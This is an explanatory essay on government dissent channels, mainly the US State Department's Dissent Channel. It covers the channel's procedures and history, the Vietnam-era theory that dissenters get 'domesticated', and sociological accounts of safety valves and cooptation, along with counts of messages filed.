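# Official Dissent Channels as Safety Valves: When Recorded Objections Neutralize Dissent

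## What is an official dissent channel, and what is the charge against it?

A dissent channel is an official procedure for subordinates to tell their superiors that they disagree with a policy or decision. The US State Department has had one since 1971, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NASA and a few other federal agencies have since set up their own. People who use such a channel usually stay in their jobs. A recorded objection is a disagreement filed by someone who still carries out the decision, or at least does not obstruct it. The principal is the person or body with the authority to make the decision, such as a minister, a secretary of state or a chief executive.

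Supporters see official dissent channels as a way to get unwelcome information to the top of an organisation, but critics think they mostly make disagreement harmless.

### One objection and the rules it met

About five years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Joseph Cassidy, an American diplomat with 20 years' service, used the State Department's Dissent Channel to challenge the US embassy's political strategy there. His account appears in *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of dissent channels at six federal agencies by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The department's Foreign Affairs Manual sets out the procedure in chapter 2 FAM 070. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), the April 1998 text of that chapter, is a fair guide to what Cassidy could expect, since The Foreign Service Journal (2016), the magazine of the diplomats' professional association,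 reprinted the same policy statement eight years after he filed.

Cassidy could file because he was a US citizen on the department's staff. In 1998 the department opened the channel to citizen employees, including re-hired retirees, at its own offices and at three other foreign affairs agencies, among them the Agency for International Development (USAID). It excluded contractors, other retirees and non-citizens. The citizenship rule excludes many people. The Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), counted 50,400 locally employed staff at American posts abroad, many of them foreign nationals, compared with 25,000 members of the Foreign Service and Civil Service combined.

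A dissent must concern a substantive question of foreign policy. Complaints about management or personnel do not qualify unless they bear significantly on policy, and reports of law-breaking, fraud or waste go to the department's Inspector General. Within those limits, an objection can still be quite narrow. *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) describes an officer in Geneva who filed a dissent against an assistant secretary's policy of opposing every new spending proposal from any United Nations body. The officer objected that such a rigid rule often did not help American interests.

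The department also treats the channel as a last resort. Staff and their supervisors should first make every effort to settle the disagreement, or report it, through ordinary cables and memos, and authors have to make sure that no other route is open. The Policy Planning Staff, a strategy office that works directly for the Secretary of State, runs the channel and may reject a message that does not meet the criteria. Employees can consult that office in confidence before they write.

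An author then writes a telegram or memorandum, marks it as a dissent message in the subject line and addresses it to the director of Policy Planning. Nobody has to clear the text. The department encourages authors to show it to their supervisors but does not require it. At an embassy, the ambassador or a designated subordinate must authorise prompt transmission, but this does not imply agreement with the message.

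When Policy Planning receives an objection, it immediately sends copies to the Secretary of State and three other top department officials, including the deputy and the head of political affairs. It also sends one to the chair of the Open Forum, a staff association that brings alternative ideas into policy debate. The director of Policy Planning may include other senior officials, to inform them or get help with the answer. Policy Planning also drafts the answer, which the Open Forum's chair must clear, but only to check that the department has followed its own procedure. So the office that answers the objection works for the person whose policy is in dispute, and no outsider reviews the substance.

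Published figures for the deadlines differ. Under the 1998 text, the director must acknowledge a message within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The Congressional Research Service gave the same figures in 2017. POGO wrote in 2020 that dissenters generally hear back within 60 days, which is probably the same deadline with the word "working" left out. Sixty working days is twelve weeks, a long time if the decision is imminent.

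Cassidy remembers hearing that someone had raised his message at a meeting of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. The government's position did not change, and he does not recall any formal reply. Policy Planning staff told him informally, long afterwards, that his memo had merit, though not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". This account rests on his memory about a dozen years later, and the department does not publish messages that recent. If he remembers correctly, his argument reached very senior officials, but the department still broke its own rule about answering it.

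In the meantime, the policy and the dissenter's duties continue. The 1998 rules do not provide for suspending a disputed policy or appealing the reply, and they do not require anyone to decide who is right. The State Department tells prospective recruits that its employees "must publicly defend U.S. government policy, despite personal reservations", and that those who cannot do so may consider other options, including resignation. Kashkett (2007), in *Prisoners of Conscience*, a column for fellow diplomats written around the time of Cassidy's message, took it for granted that career staff accept decisions they think misguided and dutifully implement them. Filing a dissent does not exempt an employee from this duty, and POGO notes that even one whose dissent has legal protection must obey lawful orders.

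The State Department forbids reprisals against people who use its dissent channel. Supervisors may not hold a dissent message against its author in an evaluation report, and anyone who retaliates can be disciplined or even dismissed. Officials who reveal a message or its author to unauthorised people face the same penalties. This secrecy shields the author from hostile colleagues, but it also keeps the disagreement from Congress and the public. Much of the debate about these channels is over which effect matters more.

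The manual, in a part with revisions dated November 2025, still allows staff who cannot agree with a report or recommendation to use the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". It is less clear whether new diplomats hear about it. AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets* relays a New York Times report that orientation training no longer mentions the channel. This evidence is second-hand, but the omission would matter a good deal if true.

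### What the channels are for, according to the people who run them

The channel's official purpose is to give leaders information. The State Department describes it as a route for views that staff cannot communicate "in a full and timely manner" by regular means, and says it wants open and uncensored debate among its professionals. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel* (2023), defend the channel's secrecy on the grounds that people write more candidly when they expect a message to stay inside the building. Sara Berndt is a historian at the department and Holly Holzer formerly oversaw the channel, so their argument is close to an insiders' case. They hold that an effective dissent aims to influence the Secretary's thinking, not to give its author the satisfaction of speaking out. They also count the channel's longevity and continued use as signs of success, but this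 is weak evidence because a channel that only soothed its users might last just as long. According to POGO, the department's original motives also included a concern about leaks among its leaders in 1971.

POGO divides dissent channels into reporting mechanisms and resolution mechanisms. A reporting mechanism only has to ensure that leaders see the objection and that the dissenter gets a reply. The State Department's channel is the best-known example. A resolution mechanism has to examine the disputed question and rule on it. In the Differing Professional Opinion process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the American nuclear industry, a panel investigates the dispute and a senior manager then decides it.

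Reporting and resolution mechanisms have different standards for failure. If the Secretary of State reads an objection, considers it and carries on as before, a reporting mechanism has done everything its designers asked of it. A resolution mechanism fails if it leaves the disputed question open. POGO judges resolution mechanisms much more likely to produce identifiable changes, but it also observes that they exist mostly in agencies where the disagreements are technical. A panel can investigate whether a valve will hold under pressure much more readily than whether to back a particular faction in a foreign country. Some of the better record of resolution mechanisms may therefore come from the kind of question these agencies handle rather than from the procedure.

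### The charge, in four claims

The charge is that dissent channels act as a safety valve, letting people express discontent in a way that protects the existing order instead of changing it. James Thomson, a former American official who wrote about the Vietnam War, described the objector's fate as "domestication", in which the organisation makes a dissenter welcome in a fixed role and the dissent loses force. The charge contains at least four claims, any one of which could be true while the others were false, though critics tend to present them as a single accusation.

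The most familiar charge is that organisations absorb objections into paperwork. Staff log the message, circulate it and draft a courteous answer, and the decision goes ahead as it would have anyway. Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat whom POGO quotes, compared the State Department's channel to a shredder. POGO found that replies often do not address the merits of the dissent. In the worst case, managers invite objections they do not intend to consider, which workplace researchers call pseudo-voice.

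An objection that fails does not prove the paperwork claim, since a principal can weigh an argument honestly and reject it. A fair test uses decision-relevant objections, those whose content could lead the principal to choose differently. The claim would be wrong as a general statement if principals sometimes changed a decision, its timing or its terms for reasons that such an objection supplied. Records showing that they had argued through the objection before rejecting it would also weaken the claim. Berndt and Holzer say that principals do make such changes, but the recent examples they have in mind remain classified, so outsiders cannot check them.

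Attention alone should not count as an effect. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits a dissent message against the dismantling of USAID with sparking essential discussions inside the government and prompting inquiries in Congress. AFSA, the diplomats' association, reports in *Trust is Gone* (2026) that the administration dismantled the agency anyway. The message may have been right and brave, and it may have had effects elsewhere, but it did not stop the decision it opposed.

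Another claim is that a dissent channel gives objectors cover, the protection from blame that a person gains because someone filed or heard an objection. An official who has objected in writing can carry out the policy and later point to the memo, or can simply feel that they have satisfied their conscience. These two mechanisms need different evidence. The first, outward kind of cover would be doubtful if colleagues, investigators and the public judged objectors who carried out a policy no more leniently than people who had kept quiet, or if objectors suffered for having filed. The second, inward kind would be doubtful if people who had registered an objection were no more willing to go along afterwards than people who had no chance to register one.

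The State Department's rules put some limit on outward cover, because an objector cannot easily show critics a secret memo. POGO reports that the department considers dissent messages less than 25 years old exempt from release under freedom of information law. For most of a career, then, the memo can protect its author only in front of the few people with access to it. This secrecy does not limit inward cover, which needs no audience.

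Critics also say that the channel gives cover to the principal, who can claim to have heard every side before deciding. But a file proving that the principal listened also proves that somebody gave a warning. Whether the file helps or hurts the principal presumably depends on what happens next. It makes the decision look careful while the policy seems to be going well or nobody is looking closely, but after a disaster it can show that the principal knew the risk and took it. The critics' claim would be weaker if inquiries, courts or voters treated leaders more harshly when an objection was on file, or if leaders tried to keep objections off the record. Leaders who expected to gain from the file would have little reason to hide it.

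This also means the file will not always protect both parties. Objectors who escape blame by producing the memo may shift the blame to their superiors. Critics who say that a recorded objection protects everyone involved need to specify whom it protects them from, and when.

The last claim is that channels divert people from resigning or speaking publicly. The economist Albert Hirschman used "voice" for trying to change an organisation from within by complaint or argument, and "exit" for leaving it. In those terms, the critics believe that an official outlet for voice uses up anger that would otherwise have led to exit or public protest, either of which might have harmed the principal more than a memo does.

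The rules do make it easier to object inside the department than outside it. The State Department reviews its employees' public statements on matters of departmental concern but exempts Dissent Channel messages from that review. This does not show that anyone who used the channel would otherwise have taken their objection outside. Some would have said nothing. Others do both. The Congressional Research Service names three Foreign Service officers, Ann Wright, John Brady Kiesling and John H. Brown, who sent dissent messages about the Iraq war and also resigned over it. Their cases show that filing a dissent does not always prevent resignation, but not how many others would have left if they had not filed.

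Testing the diversion claim properly requires comparing dissenters who have a channel with similar dissenters who do not. The claim would be in doubt if resignations and public protests did not fall after an organisation opened a channel, or if people with access to one left and spoke out as often as equally unhappy people without it. Comparing those who file with those who do not, inside a single organisation, is a poor substitute, because people who write to the Secretary of State probably feel more strongly than their silent colleagues and may be more likely to leave regardless of how the channel affects them.

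## Where does the idea of dissent as a safety valve come from?

The idea that letting people object can keep them compliant is older than any dissent channel. Sociologists had developed most of this idea by the 1950s, without government memos in mind, and James Thomson reached a similar conclusion in 1968 from his own years in Washington. These writers disagree about whom the arrangement has to satisfy: the objector, the colleagues who overrule the objector, or an outside audience. Evidence against one version of the argument may therefore not count against the others.

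### Relief without a remedy

In *The Sociology of Conflict*, an essay published in English in 1904, the German sociologist Georg Simmel thought that people can bear relationships with tyrannical, obstinate or tactless companions because they oppose them. Part of the reason is practical, since bad treatment tends to get worse if nobody protests, but Simmel considered this inessential. He was more interested in the satisfaction and relief that people get from opposition, and "the feeling that we are not completely crushed in the relationship". Without opposition, he thought, people would do whatever it took to leave. He added that opposition can have this effect even when it has no significant consequences, and even when the person never expresses it.

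This is an early form of the claim that voice replaces exit, and in Simmel's version voice can do this even when it changes nothing. He offers reflection rather than evidence, and his last step creates a problem for critics of official channels. If private resentment already gives people enough relief to stay, a diplomat who complains over lunch gets that relief too, and the employer gains little from setting up a procedure. The critics need the stronger claim that an official objection gives more relief than an unofficial one, perhaps because someone in authority has to acknowledge it.

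Lewis Coser's *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) developed Simmel's point into a theory about institutions. No society lets people express every antagonistic claim at once, so societies develop ways to channel hostility while preserving the relationship that produced it. Coser called these safety-valve institutions, which give people a substitute target for their anger or a way to release it. Joking about the boss is a small-scale example.

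According to Coser, a safety valve works by changing what people are trying to achieve. Someone who began by wanting to fix a bad situation ends up aiming "merely at releasing the tension which arose from it". Coser called a conflict realistic if the parties want a specific result and direct their efforts at whoever seems to stand in the way. They would switch methods if another looked more likely to work. In a nonrealistic conflict, people want the release itself, so almost any target will do.

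Coser did not think safety valves served an organisation especially well, because they prevent relationships from adapting to new conditions and give only partial or momentary satisfaction. He hypothesised that a social structure needs them more the more rigid it is, meaning the less it allows people to press their claims directly. The State Department, which requires its employees to defend policy in public, looks like a reasonable candidate for such a structure, though Coser did not test the hypothesis on organisations of this kind.

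He also contrasted safety valves with institutions that let people state rival claims openly. Such institutions help a group find and remove the causes of discontent. A rigid system that suppresses conflict loses a useful warning and is more likely to break down catastrophically. He expected open conflict to do the most good when the parties still share the group's basic assumptions. A diplomat who argues that the embassy has backed the wrong faction usually does share them.

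A dissent channel is not obviously a safety valve under Coser's distinction. A State Department dissent message concerns a disputed policy and goes to the Secretary whose policy it is, so the dissenter has no substitute target. On paper, this is realistic conflict. It becomes a safety valve only if dissenters stop trying to change policy and start writing for the relief of having written. Berndt and Holzer draw nearly the same distinction between influencing the Secretary and satisfying the author. Critics who borrow Coser's phrase therefore need evidence of dissenters' motives, which is harder to establish than the failure of their messages.

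### Sharing responsibility without sharing power

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) puts less weight on feelings and more on cooptation, in which an organisation takes outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to ward off threats to its stability. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming and economic development in a poor region of the American South. Its leaders said they practised grass-roots democracy by working through local people and institutions, but Selznick described much of what they did in practice as cooptation.

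Selznick distinguished two forms of cooptation. In formal cooptation, an organisation that needs legitimacy, or a convenient way to reach the public, openly gives people a place in its structure. The TVA did this with the local farmers' associations that helped run its fertiliser demonstrations. Their members took on some of the work and responsibility, but the agency kept the power to decide. In informal cooptation, an organisation responds to people who are already powerful by giving them real influence, usually without admitting it. At the TVA the main beneficiaries were the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the farm lobby, who shaped the agency's farming and land policies to suit their own interests.

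The critique of dissent channels draws on the formal half of this theory. The objector gets a recognised place in the process and some responsibility for the outcome, while the principal gives up nothing. Yet Selznick's book is at least as much about outsiders who changed the organisation that took them in. Atif Ansar's abstract, in Environment, Law, and History's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (2017), describes it as the story of how political pressures thwarted the agency's ideals. *Missing in Action* (2015), an essay on Selznick's wider legacy, also emphasises his concern with interest groups that deflect an organisation from its goals. *New Organizational Leadership*, about international bodies that bring in campaign groups and private standard-setters, takes from Selznick the warning that cooptation can shift leadership from one organisation to another.

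Cooptation can neutralise outsiders or let them capture the organisation. According to Selznick, much depends on whether the outsiders have power of their own. A desk officer who writes alone has very little, but an agency may have to listen if it invites objections from a specialist whose approval it needs or a group with allies in the legislature.

In 1977, the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan added an explanation in which the audience is outside the organisation. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Having the right departments and procedures brings legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival. But these procedures can get in the way of the work, so organisations keep them visible while letting daily activity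 depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Organisations also avoid inspecting the results too closely, since that could expose the gap.

Applied to dissent channels, this theory predicts that an organisation will tell recruits and legislators about its procedure but seldom check whether any message has changed a decision. This can happen even if objectors feel no relief and nobody is cynical, because staff can process every message in good faith while policymakers carry on unaffected. This is probably the mildest version of the paperwork charge. It is also hard to confirm, because outsiders would see much the same thing if a channel worked well in secret. To establish decoupling, a researcher would have to find out what happened to decision-relevant objections in the meetings where principals made their decisions.

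### The doubters in the Vietnam debate

Thomson (1968), who wrote the essay *How Could Vietnam Happen?* for The Atlantic, had attended some of those meetings himself. According to the Overseas Press Club of America, which gave the essay an award, he was a special assistant at the State Department from 1961 to 1964, first to Chester Bowles and then to two other senior officials. He spent the next two years on the National Security Council staff at the White House before leaving for Harvard.

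Thomson asked what had happened to the experts and doubters while the United States escalated the war, and domestication was only part of his answer. The purges of the McCarthy years had removed the State Department's best China specialists, and officers in the field remembered what had happened to colleagues who reported frankly. As Vietnam became more sensitive, senior generalists replaced people who knew the region. The leaders were exhausted, and they had staked their reputations on earlier decisions. Even a dissenter who had not been domesticated would have faced most of these obstacles, so the theory can explain only part of the escalation.

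Some doubters did stay inside, but Thomson thought a subtle process had neutralised them. Dissenters wanted to remain in the group, and those who disagreed with them had consciences to satisfy. Making dissenters feel welcome met both needs. Thomson gave himself as the least important example, confessing that he felt a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance when his senior employer at the White House called him his "favorite dove".

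George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, mattered much more. Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. As the war escalated, they periodically asked him to make his case. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had given the case against escalation a full hearing. There was very little unpleasantness, and the group stayed together. Bill Moyers, an aide to President Johnson, was the last of these institutionalised doubters. Johnson is said to have welcomed him to meetings with the words "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", so anyone who heard the greeting knew in advance what Moyers would argue.

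The essay's account of people's feelings is partly guesswork, as the phrases "I assume" about Ball and "is said to have" about Johnson show. Ball objected to the account. In his memoir, *The Past Has Another Pattern* (1982), he wrote that Johnson called him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard about his opposition would not think the leadership was divided. He resented writers who treated his long effort to get the country out of Vietnam as a stylised exercise. If Ball was right, he was less contented than the essay suggests, but the label still helped the president by hiding a real disagreement behind an assigned role.

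According to an account in The New York Review of Books, Ball was already opposing even a limited commitment during the 1961 debates, and both of the main factions considered his advice and rejected it. In the same debates, Bowles suggested making all of Southeast Asia neutral. His colleagues called the proposal "imaginative", "far-seeing" and premature, and the administration later exiled him to a lesser post. Thomson had worked for Bowles, so he had reason to know that a dissenter could suffer worse than domestication. Ball seems to have lost the argument in 1961, before he became the official doubter during the escalation, so that role cannot explain his defeat. His colleagues may simply have thought he was wrong.

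The essay's other well-known idea is the effectiveness trap, which makes officials reluctant to object in the first place. Their most valuable asset is a reputation for effectiveness, "a mysterious combination of training, style, and connections", and the most ominous thing a colleague can whisper about them is that they are beginning to lose it. They therefore give way on the present issue to stay effective on a later one. The same reasoning discourages resignation, because an official who stays may still prevent a few bad things. Thomson suspected that this reasoning had a stronger pull in governments like the American one, whose ministers have no seat in parliament to return to.

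Domestication and the effectiveness trap are different problems, though people often confuse them. A domesticated dissenter objects freely but nobody acts on the objections, whereas an official in the effectiveness trap says little or nothing. A channel that protects its users from reprisals might free the silent official to speak while making the domesticated one more comfortable. The organisation could then receive more objections without taking any of them more seriously.

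Thomson's evidence is stronger on the work that doubters did for the policy, because he describes things he did or saw rather than guessing at Ball's state of mind. The doubters' superiors thought that people with doubts were the best choice to soothe doubtful intellectuals. One senior colleague, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for the war, drafting presidential replies to important critics and meeting delegations of outraged Quakers, clergymen and academics. In September 1965 Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. His account suggests that domestication can do more than keep a dissenter quiet, because the government used these officials' doubts to defend the policy they doubted.

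### Why colleagues discount an official dissenter

Albert Hirschman took up this account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) and explained why such a dissenter loses influence. Once someone has the role, colleagues know the person's position in advance and can discount it. The dissenter may speak freely on condition of staying on the team, and so gives up the threat to resign in protest, which Hirschman considered the dissenter's strongest weapon.

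A made-up example shows how the discounting works. Suppose that an adviser objects to nine out of ten bad proposals and to three out of ten good ones. An objection from this adviser triples the odds that a proposal is bad. An adviser who objects to every proposal leaves the odds exactly where they were. Colleagues who shrug off a predictable objection may therefore be reasoning quite sensibly. They go wrong if they also ignore the adviser's reasons, because even someone who always says no can know a fact that the others have missed. Ball's opposition to another round of bombing was predictable, but his evidence need not have been. (Experiments on assigned devil's advocates take up a related question, whether it matters that the objector means it.)

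Hirschman's point about resignation assumes that the principal fears losing the dissenter. Some later writers go further and conclude that power comes only from being able to leave easily. Leonard Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously*, written fifty years after Hirschman's book, rejects this conclusion and argues that limits on exit help produce collective action and voice. Schoppa is writing about how people deal with suppliers of public goods, so applying the argument to diplomats is a stretch. But staff who cannot easily leave do have more reason to join with colleagues and press for change. If so, a dissenter who stays may still have some leverage, but may have lost most of it if they object alone.

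Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice. In an article for a health policy journal, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he noted that the book had treated speaking up as a burden on people's time, effort and perhaps money, and he discussed situations in which it becomes a benefit instead. People who find it rewarding to speak up will use dissent channels more often, and the organisation will hear more. But if the reward comes from speaking itself, people can get it without changing anything, which is close to what Simmel had described.

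### Would silence or resignation have worked better?

The claim that domestication made Ball ineffective assumes that he had a better option, and Thomson was not sure he did. He conceded that matters might have "gotten worse faster" if Ball had kept silent, or had left before his final departure in the autumn of 1966. This concession matters because a dissenter who slows a bad policy has had an effect, even if the policy continues and everyone in the room feels better for having listened. Thomson's essay cannot show whether Ball's objections slowed the escalation, because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

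A sharper reply came within months in *A 'Moral Purity' Trap?*, a set of letters by Jon Livingston and Ezra Vogel written in August 1968 and later printed by the Harvard Crimson. Livingston applied the effectiveness trap to academics and accused them of staying silent about the war to protect their links with Washington. Vogel, a Harvard sociologist who studied East Asia, agreed that the trap existed but thought there was also a "moral purity" trap. A person who remains morally pure, he wrote, "accomplishes little except to salve his own conscience". He asked whether the resignations of Thomson and two other well-known officials, Roger Hilsman and Arthur Schlesinger, had helped to change anything. According to his friends in Washington, CIA analysts, who had stayed in their jobs, had come closest to making the government see the absurdity of its policy.

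Vogel argued that walking out can soothe a conscience just as objecting from within can, and that the comfort does not show that either course is futile. His own evidence is thin, since the report about the analysts is second-hand and he admitted that scholars had failed to change the policy from inside or outside the government. His letter does not refute the description of how colleagues treated Ball, but it does undermine the advice many readers take from that description, that Ball should have resigned. The essay provides no evidence about what resignations achieve, which is needed to support that advice.

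Hirschman regretted that American officials so seldom resigned in protest, but he also saw a case for staying. In his 1970 book, he observed that when a government can do enormous harm, it may be useful for some of its more enlightened members to lack the backbone to leave, because they will still have influence when a crisis comes. He also saw a danger that the worse a policy becomes, the more an official can believe that staying is necessary to prevent something even worse, and so may never conclude that it is time to leave.

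The political scientist James C. Scott objected to the safety-valve idea itself. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he discussed carnivals and similar rituals in which people at the bottom of society were allowed to mock those at the top. The safety-valve explanation is that rulers permitted these rituals because they drained off discontent. Scott pointed out that church and state authorities often tried to suppress carnivals, which they would have had little reason to do if carnivals kept them safe. Revolts also broke out during some carnivals. One in the French town of Romans in 1580 ended in bloodshed between the town's leading citizens and its artisans. Scott also thought it was a mistake to assume that rulers had designed whatever they permitted, since subordinates might have fought for the permission and won it.

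The revolts show that a safety valve can fail, but not how often, because historians are more likely to write about one carnival that ended in killing than about the many that ended peacefully. Still, Scott's argument gives a plausible reason why licensed protest might strengthen dissent. People who gather to mock their superiors find out how many others feel as they do. A confidential memo from one author to a few senior officials does not give anyone that information. Scott's objection therefore applies better to a message that colleagues pass around for signatures than to one that a diplomat writes alone.

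### From Ball's role to an official procedure

Thomson left the government about five years before the State Department opened its Dissent Channel, so his essay describes informal roles among people who knew one another. Ball held high office and took part in the discussions, and his colleagues repeatedly asked him to object. A dissent message may instead come from a junior officer at a distant embassy who writes once, uninvited.

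Hirschman's argument about predictability does not apply well to someone with Joseph Cassidy's long service. A formal objection from such a person ought to surprise the people who receive it, which gives them a reason to pay attention. But if senior officials come to see the channel as a place where habitual complainers write, they will discount any message sent through it, whoever wrote it.

A dissent channel also mostly lacks this warmth. A memo's author gets no affectionate nickname and may never meet the Secretary of State. But a channel can meet the two needs that Thomson identified. The author keeps the job, and the officials who reject the argument can tell themselves that the department circulated it and sent a proper answer. They may even get this comfort with less effort than Ball's colleagues, who had to sit and listen to him, because a Secretary can leave the reply to the Policy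 Planning Staff.

Rules against reprisals address only part of the effectiveness trap. They can stop a supervisor from giving someone a poor evaluation for sending a dissent message, but a supervisor who follows the rules can still tell a colleague that the dissenter is losing his effectiveness.

Some of Thomson's evidence, however, supports having a formal channel. In the summer of 1964 Johnson told his chief advisers to prepare the widest possible range of options on Vietnam. They converged on bombing the North and presented it beside two alternatives that no president would choose, which amounted to blowing up the world or running away. Earlier, Frederick Nolting, the ambassador in Saigon, had refused to approve cables that reported candidly on the enemy's strengths and the South Vietnamese government's weaknesses. In both cases officials who favoured a policy controlled what their superiors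 read. The Dissent Channel's rules on clearance and transmission address this problem by barring an ambassador like Nolting from holding a message back.

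## Was the US State Department's Dissent Channel built to contain dissent, and what became of its messages?

The Dissent Channel grew out of both a State Department management reform and a quarrel between President Nixon and his diplomats over Cambodia. Writers who stress the quarrel see the channel as a way to contain dissent, while those who stress the reform usually accept its official purpose. Neither account, in its simplest form, fits the order of events.

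### Reform, protest and leaks, 1970–72

In January 1970 William Macomber, the department's under secretary for administration, launched a reform called "Diplomacy for the 70's". Berndt and Holzer report that thirteen task forces worked on it for more than five months, and that Secretary of State William Rogers received their 610-page volume of 500-odd recommendations that November. One was that officers should be free to submit a dissenting statement. The Congressional Research Service traces the channel to the task force on the "Stimulation of Creativity", and adds that Rogers wanted to hear well-argued dissent that would not otherwise reach him. Langbart (2017), in *The Dissent Channel of the Department of State*, accepts that Vietnam played a part but calls the channel a direct outgrowth of the reform. His view deserves some weight because he is an archivist at the US National Archives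 and published the founding documents.

The quarrel began in April 1970, when State Department employees wrote to Rogers to oppose the invasion of Cambodia. Sources disagree about how many people signed. Hannah Gurman, a historian of American foreign policy, counts 20 Foreign Service officers in *Dissent in the Kissinger Era* (2011), an excerpt from her book *The Dissent Papers*, and Bird counts 50. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) counts some 250 employees, including 50 Foreign Service officers, which fits Bird's figure and is probably the fullest count. Gurman's 20 may come from an earlier version of the letter, because someone leaked it while its organisers were still collecting signatures. Berndt and Holzer date the letter to November 1970, apparently by mistake, since the other accounts place it in the spring, around the start of the invasion.

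Nixon called U. Alexis Johnson, the under secretary for political affairs, in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the letter's signers. Johnson put him off. Macomber's reform had started three months before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it, but the task forces were probably still at work when the letter arrived and may well have had it in mind.

In February 1971 the department told its officers that they could submit dissenting statements without fear of penalty, but not where to send them or what would happen next. Six weeks later, staff at the US consulate in Dacca, then in East Pakistan, sent a telegram protesting that their government had failed to denounce the Pakistani army's atrocities against Bengalis. Many writers call this the first Dissent Channel message, although the department had not yet set up the channel.

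Rogers telephoned Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, about the telegram. According to Gurman, Rogers called it "miserable", "terrible" and "inexcusable". He resented the criticism, but he was more upset that the authors had distributed the telegram so widely that "it will probably leak". The department transferred Archer Blood, the head of the consulate, to another post.

This call is the strongest evidence that leaders wanted to contain dissent, because it comes from the same Secretary whose wish for new ideas supports the official account. The two positions are compatible, since Rogers could have wanted to hear his staff's views and still keep them from almost everyone else.

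The first instructions for sending dissent messages, a telegram of 4 November 1971, fit that description. The department emphasised "that all expressions of dissent remain, at least in the first instance, in-house". Macomber made the same point publicly. In The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, Gurman quotes him as calling the right of dissent very important and claiming that nobody had pushed harder for it, then adding, "But we want to keep it in the house." He also told reporters that he wanted dissent to reach people with the authority to act on it. Later that month, according to Bird, The New York Times suggested that the department had designed the channel to curb leaks.

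Gurman thinks the channel was partly public relations. On her reading, Nixon fantasised about firing dissenters, but his administration chose to celebrate dissent publicly while confining it in practice. She concedes that the channel has had little effect on foreign policy, but argues that this failure "reflects the channel's success" at quelling internal dissent in a way the public could support.

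The evidence supports Gurman on secrecy, but her claim about success goes further than the evidence. A channel that changes no policies might be quelling dissent, or it might be ineffective and leave staff as discontented as before. Telling these apart requires evidence about what diplomats would have done without the channel. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, found Gurman convincing on how presidents can use the channel to control opponents, but thought she did not fully explain Nixon's part in creating it. She implies that Macomber was more directly involved. This weakens the link between Nixon's rage and the channel's design, since Macomber had begun his reform before the Cambodia letter was written.

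The staff also shaped the channel. The chair of the Open Forum, the association of younger officers that Rogers's predecessor had formalised in 1967, objected that the November instructions did not require the department to act on a dissent. The Open Forum asked for an office that would pass each message to a small group of senior officials and respond to its recommendations. Rogers gave that job to his policy planners in December, and in April 1972 the department explained the full procedure to its posts abroad. Staff demands therefore led to the duty to reply, now the channel's main promise to its users, and in part to the short list of recipients. The Open Forum presumably wanted those recipients for their power rather than their ability to keep a secret.

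The claim that leaders built the channel to contain dissent is about half right. Reformers came up with the principle that officers could dissent, and staff pressed for dissenters to get a reply. But fear of leaks is a large part of why the department wanted to keep the whole exchange internal.

### How many messages, and what the numbers mean

Bird found no messages for 1971, four for 1972, a peak of 28 in 1977, and five in 1983. He counted 123 between the channel's creation and November 1984. Later writers have often given 123 as the total for the channel's first four decades, which is impossible because the Foreign Service Journal (2011) printed yearly figures for 1994 to 2010 that add up to 106. That would leave only 17 messages for the first 22 years, but staff sent at least 28 in 1977 alone. The later writers seem to have repeated Bird's number without its date.

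The figure of 123 may be too low even as a count to 1984. The magazine put the total at 200 by 1991, with 75 messages in Jimmy Carter's four years as president and 84 in the 12 years of Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. At least 116 must therefore have arrived before Reagan took office in 1981. Adding the eight messages that Bird reports for 1983 and 1984 brings the total to 124, without counting 1981 and 1982. The sources may have counted different kinds of messages, since about 50 of the first 200 concerned general matters such as housing allowances. Published figures for the peak year also vary, from Bird's 28 to Berndt and Holzer's 33.

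The best long-run figures come from Berndt and Holzer, who had access to the department's files. They found 404 messages in its retired holdings and an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017. The yearly totals varied widely, with two in 2000, 11 in 2001, one in 2002 and 14 in 2010. The department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees at the end of that period, so nine messages a year is roughly one for every 2,800 people, although some messages have many signers.

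Such a small number of messages cannot relieve much frustration directly. If the channel calms the department's staff, it must do so mainly by reassuring people who never use it that they could. Unlike Gurman's argument about public image, a theory that dissenters relieve their anger by writing depends on heavy use.

In 1984 Alfred Atherton, the head of the Foreign Service's personnel system, told Bird that falling use of the channel might represent "the success of the system". He argued that officials in Washington were already putting many views into policy papers and discussions, so it was a mistake to measure debate by dissent cables. He may have been right. Former senior officials told POGO much the same in 2020, and a department where people argue freely in meetings would have less need of a special procedure.

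The Carter years, however, do not fit easily with Atherton's claim that openness makes the channel redundant. Bird reports general agreement that Carter's administration encouraged use of the channel, or at least did not stigmatise it, yet use rose to its highest level. Part of the rise came from Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia who sent as many as a dozen messages in 1977. His analysis of Australian trade unions had annoyed his ambassador, and when the embassy stopped forwarding his reports, he sent them through the Dissent Channel. Without his messages the peak year looks less remarkable, but the four Carter years still average about 16 messages each, well above the later norm.

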